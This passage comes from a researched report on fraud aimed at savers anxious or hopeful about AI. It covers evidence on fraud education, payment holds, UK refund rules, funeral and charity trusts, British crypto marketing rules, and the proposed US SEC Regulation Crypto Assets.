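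Ascend sold a salvation narrative in which AI would do the work and the customer would collect the profit. A seller could easily add a doom narrative by telling an office worker that AI will take her job within two years, so she should own a store that AI runs for her. Even if the warning were right, it would not make the store profitable, and the FTC would still ask what evidence the seller had for the promised income. The FTC also pursued Growth Cave, another company that marketed AI software, and resolved that case by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *ICYMI Issue 7 February 2026* (2026).

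Fear probably makes buyers decide faster. Someone who hopes for extra income can take a month to look for customers who made money, but someone who thinks her salary is about to disappear may feel that she can't wait.

### Whether to keep saving

Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason, though he also thought full automation might come first. Their answers show that some people who raise the alarm act on it with their own money, but not how common this is, since both men are prominent and hold unusually strong views.

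Sam Kirchner, an electrical technician who co-founded Stop AI, moved from Seattle to San Francisco and lived in a homeless shelter for four months. In a 2024 podcast he said that activists didn't care about getting criminal records "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". Stop AI was a loose group of volunteers, not a registered charity. In November 2025 it announced that it had expelled Kirchner for assaulting a member who had refused him access to its funds. The group said that he never got the money, and that it had told the police it feared he might harm AI developers. He disappeared, and a judge issued a warrant after he missed a court hearing.

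Most people who fear AI have much less reason to change their plans than Camping's followers, who were almost certain of the date and so saw their savings as nearly worthless. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will make his savings useless within ten years should still value $100,000 set aside for then at $90,000, so he still has a good reason to save. That 10% is close to the figure that Anthropic's head of alignment gave for extinction.

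The expectation that AI will transform the economy is harder to turn into advice. Savings will matter less if AI makes everything cheap and governments share the gains, but they may be all people have to live on if AI takes their jobs and the gains aren't shared. People who don't know which to expect should be very reluctant to hand over a pension, whether they are promised that it will help save the world or make them rich.

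## Which protections have been tested, and what the law now covers

A three-minute video can make people much warier of fraudulent investments, but without a reminder the effect is gone six months later. There is less evidence about most other protections, because regulators tend to check whether firms follow a rule without measuring how much money it saves. American law protects some of the money people pay in advance for funerals and graves. It is unclear whether those rules cover preserved brains, and they don't cover digital copies of the dead.

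### How quickly a lesson about fraud wears off

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested fraud education on 1,976 American adults in May 2019. Two of the four researchers worked for the educational foundation of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The team randomly assigned people to a video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques: promises of enormous returns, claims of expertise, talk of how many similar people have already joined, time pressure, and small favors that make the listener feel obliged. Participants then read three investment pitches, two of them adapted from real frauds, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest.

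Interest in the fraudulent pitches averaged 5.4 among people who had no lesson, 3.0 among those who read the text and 3.2 among those who watched the video, a drop of about 40%. Interest in the honest pitch, copied from a large brokerage, fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.5 with the text and 4.8 with the video, so the lesson mostly improved people's judgment rather than scaring them off investing. People without a lesson thought they were slightly less likely to lose money on the frauds than on the honest investment.

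After three months, half of the people who had received a lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder. Three months later, 1,780 participants rated a larger set of pitches. People who had received only one lesson were about as interested in the frauds as people who had received none. The reminder lowered interest in the frauds by about 0.55 points, roughly a quarter of the original effect. People who got the reminder were still more interested in the frauds (5.2) than in the honest investments (4.6).

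The reminder made almost no difference to the third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of numeracy and reasoning. In that group, people who had only read the text came to think a loss on the frauds was *less* likely, by about six percentage points. Burke and colleagues suggest that education may still save a lot of money, since financially sophisticated people invest more and may be bigger targets.

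Nobody in the experiment put up any money or had to turn down a fellow church member, so the results may not apply to affinity fraud. Some of the techniques also appear in honest appeals. For instance, MIRI's matching offer had a midnight deadline, and Nectome's discounts expired in April.

Warnings about a specific scam may work while that scam is still going around. Burke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which callers warned past fraud victims by phone. Two to four weeks later, the victims were better at resisting telemarketers, particularly those pitching the scheme the caller had described. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria, in which well-timed lessons improved knowledge and raised trust in digital financial services. But knowing more about fraud doesn't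 always mean losing less to it, and *Too Good To Be True*, an Innovations for Poverty Action report on investment fraud in the Philippines, describes the record of financial education as mixed.

### Stopping a payment or refunding it

A bank or broker can also step in when a customer tries to send the money. FINRA lets American brokerages delay a suspicious withdrawal or trade by a customer aged 65 or over, or by a younger adult who can't protect themselves because of an impairment. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and extensions can bring the total to 55. Brokerages must also make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, whom they may call if they suspect exploitation. The contact has no power over the account. In April 2026 the state securities regulators' association, NASAA (2026), urged Congress to preserve similar "report-and-hold" powers under state law,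 but its support doesn't show how much money these holds save.

Holds probably work better against phone scams by strangers than against affinity fraud. A retiree who wants to invest with her minister will sound calm and confident, so the broker's employee may see no reason to stop her. Her trusted contact may well belong to the same congregation and have money in the same scheme.

British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This helps against someone who poses as the customer's builder, but it would not have stopped Leor Moshe, because his investors paid the company they meant to pay.

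Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into making a bank transfer. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, put the cost of this fraud in the United Kingdom at more than £500 million a year. The victim's bank refunds up to £85,000 and recovers half from the bank that received the transfer. The victim's bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was too vulnerable to take proper care.

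The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, reported that banks returned well over 80% of eligible losses in the first months. That figure doesn't show whether fewer people fell for scams. Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, and the regulator cut the planned cap from £415,000 shortly before the rule took effect. But a bank that has to pay half of a refund also has a good reason to close fraudsters' accounts.

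The rule would cover a Londoner who transferred £20,000 to an invented AI trading firm, but not if she first moved the money to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sent the fraudster coins from there. NovaTech took deposits in cryptocurrency, so its investors would mostly have had no claim. Customers of an honest company that fails, as HereAfter did, have no claim either. Americans who make a transfer themselves generally have no federal right to a refund, even if somebody lied to them.

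### Who holds the money for a funeral or a grave

People who pay for their own funeral or grave can't check whether they got what they paid for, any more than a cryonics customer can. State law therefore usually makes the seller hand part of the money to somebody else. Rules for some other products and for charities also decide who controls the money:

| Rule | Who holds the money | When the seller or charity can use it | Newer services it might cover |
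|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid funeral trust | A trustee such as a bank, or an insurer | After providing the funeral | Brain preservation, in some states |
| Cemetery care fund | A trustee, permanently | Only the investment income, for upkeep | Preserved bodies, if the state treats the building as a cemetery |
| Crowdfunding escrow | A bank or similar third party | Once the campaign reaches its target | Shares or tokens sold through a registered crowdfunding site |
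| Charity registration | The charity itself | When its directors decide, for its stated purposes | Nonprofit preservation and AI-safety groups, but usually not churches |

States differ on how much of the price of a prepaid funeral must go into a trust. New York requires all of it, while some others let the seller keep a share. Somebody also has to check the trust. National Prearranged Services, a Missouri company, sold prepaid funerals in many states while its managers drained the trusts and insurance policies meant to pay for them. It collapsed in 2008, with losses of more than $450 million.

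Whether these laws cover brain preservation depends largely on how a state classifies it. Cryonics groups have usually accepted bodies as anatomical donations, a legal category meant for medicine and research, which helps keep them outside funeral law. In 2003 Michigan ordered the Cryonics Institute, near Detroit, to stop accepting bodies, and the next year it licensed the institute as a cemetery. A 2004 Arizona bill would have put Alcor under the state's funeral board, but it did not pass. Neither episode determines how the law applies in Oregon, where Nectome operates.

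A cemetery care fund typically gets a tenth or more of the price of a plot. On a $4,000 plot, a 10% contribution earning 4% gives the cemetery $16 a year for upkeep. Nectome planned to contribute a similar share, $30,000 per client, or 12% of its list price. But a cemetery usually has to pay into the fund once the buyer has paid for the plot, while Nectome planned to pay only when it preserved the client. A cemetery-style rule would have done almost nothing for HereAfter's customers, since a tenth of their $199.99 would have earned about 80 cents a year at the same rate.

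No general American law requires sellers to put presale money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the seller delivers. Some products have their own rules. Investors in a crowdfunded start-up, for example, can usually cancel until 48 hours before the deadline, and the company gets nothing unless it reaches its target. For ordinary goods ordered online, the FTC requires the seller to ship on time or offer a refund, but the seller can hold the money in the meantime. That rule might cover a humanoid robot sold as merchandise. It doesn't cover services, so it wouldn't help someone who paid for an avatar subscription or a Nectome presale.

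### What charities must publish and churches need not

Charity law relies mostly on public disclosure. Most states require charities to register before they ask residents for money, and most larger tax-exempt groups have to show their annual tax return to anyone who asks. Such a return exposed the fraud at New Era. If directors misuse the money, the state's attorney general can sue them, but donors can't get their money back just because they change their minds. The Supreme Court's *Madigan* ruling also lets states pursue fundraisers who lie about where the money goes.

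Churches have much more privacy. Federal law treats them as tax-exempt without an application and excuses them from filing the annual return, and many states exempt them from registering as charities. The IRS can't begin an inquiry into a church's tax status until a senior official has recorded reasonable grounds for doubting it. The main argument for these exemptions is that officials who supervise a church's finances may end up supervising its religion. But the exemptions also leave donors to a dishonest church, such as Greater Ministries, with almost no public filings to check.

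An AI-themed church could claim the same exemptions, because the IRS considers features such as regular services and an established congregation, not whether the doctrine is true. Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to promote a "Godhead" based on AI, obtained tax-exempt status in 2017. When it closed, it gave its remaining money, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. A tax-exempt church has to pass on its remaining money in this way, so its founder can't keep it. People who bought CRUST or MEMEOTHY have no such protection, because they bought a token from an unknown seller.

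### Rules inside congregations and on platforms

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints says in its handbook for leaders that members who commit affinity fraud may lose their membership, and that no one may imply the church sponsors their business. Nobody seems to have measured whether such rules reduce losses. Such rules also depend on leaders who aren't investors themselves, but the Bonillas first heard of INDXcoin from a minister who had bought it.

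Online forums mostly rely on open argument. On LessWrong, for example, readers got Nectome's founder to concede that the fruit fly upload was only partial. But open argument couldn't help the people whom NovaTech's promoters recruited in private WhatsApp chats.

Large platforms could refuse to carry the advertisements. Since 2021 Google has required most companies that advertise financial products in Britain to prove that the national regulator has authorized them. Meta has been more tolerant. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too broad.

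### Britain's 24-hour wait

Since October 2023, firms that market cryptocurrency in Britain have faced much stricter rules, with penalties of up to two years in prison, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*. First-time customers must wait at least 24 hours before a firm can show them a direct offer. They also get a risk warning with their name on it, take a knowledge test, and, if they are ordinary investors, declare that they will keep high-risk investments to 10% of their net assets. The rules also ban sign-up and refer-a-friend bonuses. Deason and colleagues found that referral rewards are associated with bigger Ponzi schemes, which is good support for that ban.

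The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which wrote the rules, checked a sample of firms. All of them imposed the wait, according to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), but when it ended, several did not make the option to leave as prominent as the option to continue. The tests were often too easy. In one, the correct answer was always much longer than the others, and in another "all of the above" was right every time it appeared. Some firms told customers what financial details to enter in order to qualify.

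The FCA hasn't shown that the rules reduced losses. British ownership of cryptocurrency fell from 12% of adults in 2024 to 8% in 2025, but typical holdings grew, and the 2024 figure was a record set after the rules took effect. *Cryptoassets consumer research 2025 (Wave 6)* reports that the FCA has issued over 2,300 alerts and taken down more than 1,000 scam websites since October 2023, though new sites are cheap to make. In the same survey, current and former owners most often said they first heard of cryptocurrency from friends and family (32%). Marketing rules don't cover a friend who recommends a coin without acting as a business.

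A day's wait would matter most for memecoins, because half of the coins that graduate on pump.fun do so within minutes. But the wait applies only to a customer's first purchase through each firm, and it works only if the firm obeys. In December 2024 the FCA warned that pump.fun might be operating without permission, and the site blocked British visitors within days. The Bonillas would probably have bought INDXcoin even after a day's wait, since they believed in it for months.

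Regulation can also make a product look safer than it is. Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, gave 10,817 people an imaginary £1,000 to keep as cash or divide among four investments, one of them bitcoin. Participants who read that cryptocurrency was regulated put more into it, mostly at the expense of the other investments. Many wrongly believed they had protections that the scenario did not include, and a fuller explanation corrected only some of these beliefs.

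### The American retreat

The US government, by contrast, has cut back its cryptocurrency enforcement. In April 2025 the Justice Department closed its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the department was not a regulator and that the previous administration had used prosecutions to regulate the industry. He told prosecutors to concentrate on people who defraud investors or use cryptocurrency for crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking, and to stop pursuing exchanges for what their users do. Democratic senators objected that this would help the criminals who depend on those exchanges. Prosecutors have kept bringing cases against alleged fraudsters, and they won Brent Kovar's conviction more than a year after the team closed.

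On August 18, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed "Regulation Crypto Assets", which would let many sellers of coins avoid the usual registration. A seller could raise up to $5 million over four years under a "startup exemption", or up to $75 million a year under a larger one. Both would require a written description of the project, but only the larger one would require financial statements. The proposal would also override state registration rules for these sales.

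Anyone could buy under the startup exemption, according to Skadden's *SEC’s Regulation Crypto Assets Is a Major Step Toward Clarity* (2026). Under the larger exemption, ordinary investors could put in up to 10% of their annual income or net worth, whichever is greater. A couple would need an annual income or net worth of at least $700,000 to invest $70,000, the amount the Bonillas put in.

The proposal also sets out when a coin whose sale meets the Howey test would stop being subject to securities law. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026), a seller could file a form certifying that it had completed the promised work or permanently stopped doing it. If the seller also met the other conditions, the coin would no longer count as part of an investment contract. This makes sense for a network that runs without its founders. It is harder to defend for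 a promoter who has run out of money and given up, though the certificate shouldn't excuse lies he told when he sold the coins.

In *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that many existing rules date from the 1930s and don't fit crypto assets. In his view, they drove projects abroad, where American law protects investors less and some investors have lost everything. Sellers who could not realistically register may prefer simpler disclosures to none. But this argument concerns sellers who want to obey the law, and the Petions ran NovaTech from Florida and Panama without registering anywhere.

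In November, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee asked Atkins to withdraw the proposal, writing that it "only serves to help crypto assets escape from the SEC’s regulatory regime", as quoted in *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). They also objected that some sellers could raise money without publishing basic financial statements, according to EconoTimes' *Warren, Van Hollen Urge SEC to Withdraw ‘Reg Crypto,’ Repeal Tokenized-Stock Exemption* (2026). States and watchdog groups had already called the plan dangerous, while the industry asked for higher limits, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*.

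The Regalados raised about $3.4 million from INDXcoin, which would have been within the startup exemption's limit. If they had met the exemption's other conditions, they could have sold to the same retirees without registering or providing financial statements. Those statements might have shown that they had set nothing aside for people who wanted to cash out. Colorado could still have sued them for misleading investors, because the proposal overrides only state registration and qualification rules. But the state would have had a much harder time bringing its claims against people who took commissions for selling an unregistered security.

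The proposal is not yet in force. The senators can't make the SEC withdraw it, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will have more power to question the agency from January. A law would be harder to reverse, and Atkins wants Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill that would set rules for cryptocurrency markets. In September Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, warned that the bill would weaken states' power to protect investors from cryptocurrency scams (Minnesota Attorney General's Office press release, 2026). NASAA has asked Congress not to narrow the definition of an investment contract, which state regulators use against new kinds of cryptocurrency scam.
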